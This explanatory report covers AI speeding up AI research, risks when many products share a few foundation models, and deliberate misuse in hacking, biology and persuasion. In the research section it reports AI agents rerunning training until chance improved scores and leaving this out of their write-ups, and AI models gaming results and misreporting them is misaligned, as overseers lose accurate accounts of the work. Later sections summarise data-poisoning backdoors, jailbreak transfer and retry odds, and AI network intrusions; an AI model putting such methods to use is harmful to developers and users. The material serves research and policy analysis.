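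Anthropic's engineers also each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and the weak pass-through in the software firms Chen and Stratton studied is a good reason to agree.

A September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development gives a figure closer to research itself. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. If Claude's share took no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, the bottleneck formula gives a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the true effect could be larger.

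Anthropic also has each new model try to speed up the same piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Models improve fastest on tasks like this one, where results are easy to check. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

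### Whole research projects

For models to keep making better models without people, they would have to find a promising idea, test it properly and notice when it has failed, as well as speed up a given program.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes, and neither AI had seen the paper. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch adjusted for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew.

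Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mostly left this out. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If people have to check every result, they lose much of the time saved. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

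Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra computing power for experiments.

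The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents used less than half of their budgets. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

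Both studies are small. Epoch tested one technique, and Kirgis and colleagues tested two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, which may have biased them. But the agents' papers broke the conference's page limit, so bias is unlikely to be the only reason they were rejected.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose experiments, suggests the opposite. It compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. Each model or person chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about 30 times as much per run. This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every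 14 months before.

Choosing experiments well matters for the loop because chips are scarce. A company whose experiments are twice as informative has, in effect, twice the computing power for research, which eases one of the main limits on the loop's speed. Models now reach a good result with less computation, but their final scores are not improving any faster and still double about every 14.6 months.

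TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test the choice of what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found Fable 5 well behind human experts at that kind of judgment. Asked to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, it agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert and 50% for guessing.

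These results and METR's can all be true. People at Anthropic can choose the directions and let models do the well-defined work within them, which would speed up progress a lot without the loop running by itself. How much models can speed up progress this way depends on how much of AI development is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement of a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know, and nobody outside the leading companies is well placed to find out. The tests also used models available to the public, while Anthropic's researchers have stronger ones.

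### What the forecasters changed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates five days after METR published. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", defined as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest forecast, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now every member expects it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

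They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 (median) |

The first three continue a recent trend. The full model includes the feedback loop, so automation in one month raises the pace in the next. To match it to METR's finding, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth from May to November was slower in the remaining runs than in most of the others.

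The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because two of them rely on Anthropic's own data and another relies on METR's reading of that data. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly, warn of possible errors, and have not worked out why their earlier model was so far off. Even in the most aggressive version of that model, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%.

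Such an unlikely result could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong, and the forecasters mostly concluded that it was the model. But with METR's lower figure of 1.4, the part due to AI is about 1.3, at the top of the range AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year. The move to 2027 therefore depends heavily on METR's central estimate and on a judgment about causes, the evidence for which Anthropic has redacted.

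## What new risks arise when many uses rest on a few models?

Faster progress leaves less time to find a model's faults. If a recruiter's screening tool, a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-taking software all run on the same foundation model, a fault in that model can appear in all three in the same week.

### Abilities that nobody listed in advance

In 2021, Steinhardt worried mainly that risks could appear before anyone had prepared for them. A model can gain an ability, such as hacking, when its developer just makes it larger or trains it for longer. Steinhardt estimated that new abilities took between six months and five years to go from first signs to widespread use, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. Developers also can't easily replace a model's training data once many products depend on the model, which slows the response further.

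This argument is strongest if abilities appear suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the sudden jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has *L* parts and a model gets each part right with probability *p*. If only a completely correct answer counts, and mistakes in different parts are independent, then

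share of answers marked correct = *p*^*L*

For an answer with ten parts, this gives:

| Accuracy on each part | Average number of parts right | Answers marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The model gets only one and a half more parts right at 95% than at 80%, but its score rises from 11% to 60%. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would score zero more often than not, so it would seem to lack the ability.

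Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 and related models, which had seemed to learn arithmetic suddenly. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent.

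All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, though. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a break-in that needs ten steps fails if any one of them fails. A model can therefore become useful or dangerous suddenly, even if its accuracy on each step improves smoothly. People who measure its accuracy on each step can anticipate the change.

Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that MMLU scores began to rise only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gives credit for nearly right answers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different random seeds fell into two distinct groups, again under a continuous score. Whether a model learned to handle longer numbers seems to have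 depended on chance. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also objects that the test Schaeffer and colleagues used for jumps is too strict. Under that test, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not count as a jump.

Developers can forecast a larger model's loss fairly well but are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. Post-training adds uncertainty, since models trained with similar amounts of computation can perform very differently after it (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). Measuring the steps only helps with abilities that somebody has thought to test.

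Claude Mythos Preview may be a recent example. Anthropic initially gave it only to selected organizations because of its skill at finding security flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that Anthropic trained it directly to find security flaws. Outsiders can't tell which is true without the training records.

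### Faults that products inherit

A company that builds on someone else's model inherits what that model has learned, including stereotypes. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave four open models sentences like "The nurse thanked the mechanic because she had stayed late" and recorded whom each model took "she" to mean. They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, then by prompting it to do the task, as a company would. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male. The results with and without prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

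A high correlation means the same occupations leaned the same way, but the size of the bias could still change. With a simple prompt, the average gap fell from 22% to 10% in Llama 3 70B, but only from 37% to 28% in the smaller Llama 3 8B. Prompts written specifically to reduce bias did not work consistently.

Prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so the stereotypes will probably persist. Earlier studies mostly looked at models like BERT after further training on a task, and they usually found little connection between bias before and after that training. Further training may break the connection, but many of those studies also measured bias differently at the two stages, which could have hidden a connection.

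Some faults are planted deliberately, such as a backdoor, which stays inactive until a certain trigger appears in the model's input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. More clean data therefore did not reduce the danger, contrary to what many people had assumed. The number could differ for today's leading models, which are far larger, and for faults more complex than producing gibberish.

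A backdoor in a base model can also survive when another developer adapts the model. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), one backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after further training on thousands of clean examples. These examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model to ignore it.

Deliberately removing backdoors works better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second backdoor whose trigger they knew, then trained the model to stop responding to it. Across 115 experiments with a small open model, planting the second backdoor removed about 56% of the original backdoors, and the training that followed removed almost all the rest. A company needs the model's parameters to do this, and it probably won't try unless it suspects a backdoor.

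Products also inherit weak safeguards from the models they are built on. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that models built on the same base failed to refuse almost exactly the same harmful prompts.

The file that contains a model can be unsafe too, because some formats can run hidden code when a program opens them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found 3,757 of these models in the code of more than 5,000 open-source projects. Developers had also trained 419 more models from them. In the code they analysed, the researchers found no sign that developers had checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it. A flag means only that a file could be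 dangerous, and most of these models may never have harmed anyone.

### When every employer makes the same mistake

Employer after employer rejected Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It seems to have given him lower scores because of a mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites his case as an example of what critics fear from algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone in a field makes decisions with the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop.

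Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of being rejected by all three. That chance rises to 20% if the employers share one model that gives each applicant the same result every time. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

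Hedden and Raghavan object that this kind of calculation assumes a fixed pass mark. That is realistic for loans or screening CVs, but the number of jobs is usually limited. If three employers have one vacancy each, they will hire three people whichever algorithms they use. Sharing an algorithm then changes who is left without a job, but not how many. It could make a whole social group either more or less likely to be excluded, depending on how biased the available algorithms are.

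A shared algorithm can also lead to worse decisions overall, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use its own ranking of the applicants or a more accurate shared one. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

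The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either is still better, on average, than the second choice. It also assumes that a firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the shared ranking, although they would hire better people if both kept their own.

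This happens because a second, independent ranking can correct the first one's mistakes. If the shared ranking puts the best applicant last, both firms miss that person, but if each firm has its own ranking, the second firm may still find them.

For example, suppose three applicants are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. (Each additional pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and by 0.46 for the shared one.) The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

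| | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm gains by choosing the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both choose it, each gets 2.236 instead of 2.241. This tiny loss would disappear if the shared ranking put the best applicant first 61% of the time. The theorem shows that greater accuracy does not guarantee better results for everyone, but it does not show that the harm is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the greatest possible loss in a related model of hiring, also finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

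Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm's mistakes can go undiscovered. If the algorithm underrates a new kind of applicant, nobody hires such people, so nobody learns that the rating was wrong. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely to produce enough information to identify the better of two options.

### Whether several suppliers help

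Employers could avoid some of these problems by using different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

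Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have picked the same quarter. Using several suppliers therefore helped a great deal, but the employers' decisions were still far from independent. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, in which case every employer was right to reject them.

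*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share. If an event with only a 10% chance happens, all sensible forecasters will have made a similar error by giving it a low probability, even if they worked independently.

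The choice of baseline also matters for Kim and colleagues' results, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on which baseline, models and questions researchers choose.

Running the same model many times helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents with the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

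### Dependence on a few companies

Products that share a model also fail at the same time. Suppose each model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If a hospital has ten tools that run on ten separate models, it loses each tool for about 44 hours, mostly at different times, and staff can usually work around one missing tool. If all ten tools run on the same model, the hospital loses all ten at once.

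A second supplier can help. If two services are each down 0.5% of the time, independently, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. This works only if the hospital has already tested its tools on both models and the two suppliers do not depend on the same data centre.

Companies can also lose access for political or commercial reasons, as happened when the US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable. Most developers in Hua's study could switch to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic makes that model too. If the directive had covered all of Anthropic's models, these developers would have had to change suppliers.

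Few companies can offer an equal replacement for the best models, partly because training one is expensive. Only five of the 18 models in the ORGWorld test completed at least a fifth of its simulated workdays, so a company that wants an agent for this kind of work has few to choose from. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, but many are adaptations of others, so this figure is a poor measure of how many independent suppliers exist.

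Having few suppliers also gives private companies power over public functions. If a government agency uses a commercial model to answer questions about benefits, the developer's decisions about what the model may say affect everyone who asks.

Anthropic used this power more directly when it released Mythos Preview. Before any wider release, the company let Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, several other large organizations and more than 40 smaller or less prominent ones use the model to look for flaws in their own software. It gave them $100 million in credits and donated another $4 million to open-source organizations. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant a private company decided who could protect their systems first.

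Competition limits such power to some extent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. If it also did so in practice, organizations outside Anthropic's programme could have turned to OpenAI.

### What sharing makes easier

When many products share a model that runs on its developer's servers, a fix to the model reaches all of them at once. If each company used a separate system, each would have to find and repair the fault itself, and many would never look for it. But a bad update spreads just as quickly, so developers have good reason to try each change on a small share of users first.

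Fixing a model doesn't automatically fix copies that have already been downloaded. Nguyen and colleagues describe a flagged classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Developers had trained 24 other models from it, some of which inherited its unsafe file format. Fixing the original doesn't fix those models unless their owners also act.

One shared model can also be tested more thoroughly than a thousand separate ones. A $10 million testing budget could all go to the shared model, while a thousand systems would get $10,000 each, enough for 200 hours of work at $50 an hour. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from one algorithm than from the combined effect of many. But each use must still be tested too. The telephone company would still have to check how the model sorts its own complaints.

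Greater accuracy can also outweigh the loss of diversity. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers hired the most suitable people when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Employers might do better still by combining several rankings into one and sharing it, which worked best in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations. But those simulations assumed that the rankings' errors were independent, and Kim and colleagues found that this is least likely for the most accurate language models.

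## How do general models change the danger of deliberate misuse?

A swindler has no use for a telephone company's complaint classifier. A general model that answers complaints, however, could also write a convincing fake letter from the company in almost any language and help build the fake website that the letter links to.

### Knowledge that helps both sides

A doctor has to know what dose of a painkiller is fatal to treat an overdose, and a poisoner could use the same fact. This overlap between helpful and harmful knowledge is especially large in computer security. Programmers have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and a good way to confirm a suspected flaw is to write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI suggests that Claude Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is good at writing exploits. If Anthropic trained that skill out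 of the model, it would hinder defenders as well as attackers. Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can be hard to restrict harmful uses in this field without slowing defensive work.

Developers can sometimes remove a dangerous ability without making a model much less useful for legitimate purposes. The same report describes filtering sexual content out of training data as an increasingly effective obstacle to making fake intimate images, and most legitimate uses of an image model don't depend on that content. Removing dangerous abilities is harder in biology and security because the useful and harmful knowledge are largely the same.

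Some specialised systems carry similar risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. These tools usually need a trained operator, but a general model may be able to do part of the operator's job.

### What a model adds

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds very little if dozens of online videos already show how.

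To estimate marginal risk, researchers can give the same task to people with search and a model, people with search alone, and people with neither. Suppose 14 in 100 succeed with both, 10 with search alone, and 2 with neither. People with the model succeed seven times as often as people with no help, but only 1.4 times as often as people with search alone. Only the second ratio matters for marginal risk, because anyone planning harm can use a search engine. Many trials therefore leave out the group with neither.

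Even a good trial measures only part of the risk. Roughly,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and the marginal risk is the difference between this product with the model and without it. Trials measure the change in the chance of success. A model could also tempt more people to try, or let one person try against a thousand targets. If it made success 1.4 times as likely and doubled the number of attempts, the expected harm would be 2.8 times as large.

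### How well models can break into networks

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics who had considered the two models equal had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had relied on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

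It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded in 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026, when Anthropic released the model to selected partners, and 262% above it in May. However, the partners were also spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE says some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognizing a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

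Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the test could not show whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the hardest one in every completed run, without human help, although the institute had not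 planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time on the same network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network, and that the fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

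*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved every network attack simulation challenge but only 52% of the evasion challenges, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The model never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Irregular still concluded that attackers using it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets.

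### What attackers are doing with them

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in attacks. It could not establish whether their use of AI had made attacks more common or more severe, because it is hard to prove what caused a change, as Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* points out.

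*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were mostly using agent software written for testing a company's own defences, and ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited only familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key, and the agency judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents were also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

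A week later, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). The two statements are compatible because the first describes attacks with tools that criminals already have, while the second describes what the best models can do. Those abilities will probably reach more attackers as open models catch up.

### Attackers or defenders?

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before anyone else does, and once they fix a flaw in a shared program, everyone who installs the update is protected. Some also had early access to Mythos Preview. In Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the head of the NCSC says that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. As of early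 November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Somebody still has to check each reported flaw, write a repair and make sure that the repair doesn't break anything else. Fewer false alarms make the checking quicker, but they don't speed up the repair or the testing.

Users then have to install the repair, and attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install updates, and an attacker needs 25 days to turn an update into an exploit, so the hospital is exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. To get back to five, it would have to install every update within six days, which is difficult when some machines can't be switched off.

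Dave Chismon of the NCSC gives a more general reason to expect attackers to benefit first (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well when success is this easy to measure. Models have improved fastest on such tasks. Defence often lacks such a clear measure. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad update or firewall rule can shut down the company it was supposed to protect, so a person has to approve each change.

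Chismon's argument applies best to the next few years. It concerns how organizations run their networks and is weaker for software developers, who can test a repair before releasing it. If developers use AI to clear the backlog of old flaws and check new code before release, widely used and well-maintained software could end up safer than before. Old equipment that nobody updates will not benefit, and attackers will be able to find its weaknesses more easily every year.

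### Biology

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether models help novices with biological work that could be misused. Both compared people who had the internet and models from mid-2025 with people who had only the internet.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that experts also tried, novices with models beat experts who could use only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have held them back. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

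The second study took place in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five tasks that represent the stages of producing a virus. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using models, but no training in laboratory techniques. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

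These percentages represent four people and five people, so they provide very little evidence. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is consistent with no effect, but it makes a fourfold effect like the one in the computer study unlikely.

The trial was large for its kind but too small to reliably detect a benefit from models. Hong and colleagues had planned it expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did get further on average, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

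Many biologists would attribute the difference between the two studies to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working in a laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show manual techniques.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague (2026), found that wrong advice from the models was another cause. The models had often made mistakes about planning that needed no laboratory skill. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people with models reached the practical stage with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, although people who got the plan right may also have been better at the practical work. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly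 written questions.

This makes it risky to rely on the trial's reassuring result. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that biosecurity experts place too much trust in laboratory inexperience as a safeguard. The best check would be a new trial with current models, which could well find a larger effect.

Neither study can give the probability of an attack. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. A real attacker would face further obstacles but might also have more time, money or skill than a student volunteer.

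### Persuasion and fraud

Researchers can measure persuasion more easily because they can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects results from several experiments. The table gives the change in people's beliefs in percentage points, though the experiments measured it in different ways.

| What people read or discussed | Participants | Change with AI | Change with human content |
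|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues, written text | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Policy issues, conversation | 76,977 | 12 | not tested |
| Political propaganda, written text | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Trivia questions, conversation | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
| Conspiracy theories, conversation | 2,190 | 16.5 (less belief) | not tested |

Models write text that is about as persuasive as text written by people, so their marginal risk lies mainly in the low cost of producing it. Conversation may be different, since a model can answer each person's objections without tiring. In the experiment on belief in conspiracy theories, which used persuasion for a good purpose, the effect lasted at least two months. Larger models are more persuasive, but only by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in training computation.

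These effects may be smaller outside experiments, where people see competing arguments and aren't paid to read to the end. Propagandists also have to distribute their messages, which often costs more than writing them. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns run with their models found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1% of posts flagged as misleading on social media were AI-generated.

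Fraudsters need to fool only a few people. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Labels offer limited protection. In another study, people recognised 10.7% of AI-generated videos without a warning and 21.6% with one. Nobody knows how much money people lose to such fraud, partly because victims are embarrassed to report it.

The same skill has harmless uses, such as helping customers complain to companies. By one estimate, AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints people wrote themselves.

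### Refusals and limited release

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check prompts and responses. Attackers try to get around these safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

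Stricter filters block more legitimate users. Suppose one user in 10,000 intends harm, and a filter blocks 99% of these attackers and 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it blocks 99 of the 100 attackers and 9,999 legitimate users. A security researcher whose work looks like an attack is much more likely than most users to be blocked by mistake.

One way to reduce this burden is to treat users differently. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it has flagged as high risk. This spares most people the extra refusals, provided that the company can tell who is dangerous, but a careful attacker will try to look like an ordinary customer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used older models, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the safeguards.

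A developer can also delay general release so that defenders can prepare. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research institute IAPS, calls Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview "differential access". The head start can be short. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met its "Critical" threshold, which covers models that can break into many well-protected critical systems without human help. It first gave the model to a limited set of organizations and planned to extend access to all paying ChatGPT users within days. Few defenders can find and fix many vulnerabilities in that time, so the protection depended mostly on the model's refusals.

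### Open-weight models

These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Once people can download the parameters, they can train the refusals away or leave out the filters. The developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model, so a mistaken release can't be undone.

As long as open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, the safeguards on closed models give defenders some time, and how much depends on how quickly open models catch up. For example, if open models took six months to match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking, limited release and refusals would give defenders about that long. By about the middle of 2027, anyone could then download a model that good, without the refusals.

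There are also good reasons to release models openly. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building and no company or government can cut off its access. Researchers can examine the parameters, which Huang and colleagues needed in order to remove backdoors. Small organizations can use open models to search their own software for flaws, even if no developer would invite them into a programme like Anthropic's. Open models also limit the power of the few companies that build the most advanced models.

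Supporters of open release add that its marginal risk is often small. If attackers can already download a similar model, or buy access to a better one from an illegal reseller, one more open model changes little. This is true of each release, but small increases can compound over a series. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10% compared with the one before, the total risk becomes 2.6 times as large. Comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with search alone, shows the total increase.

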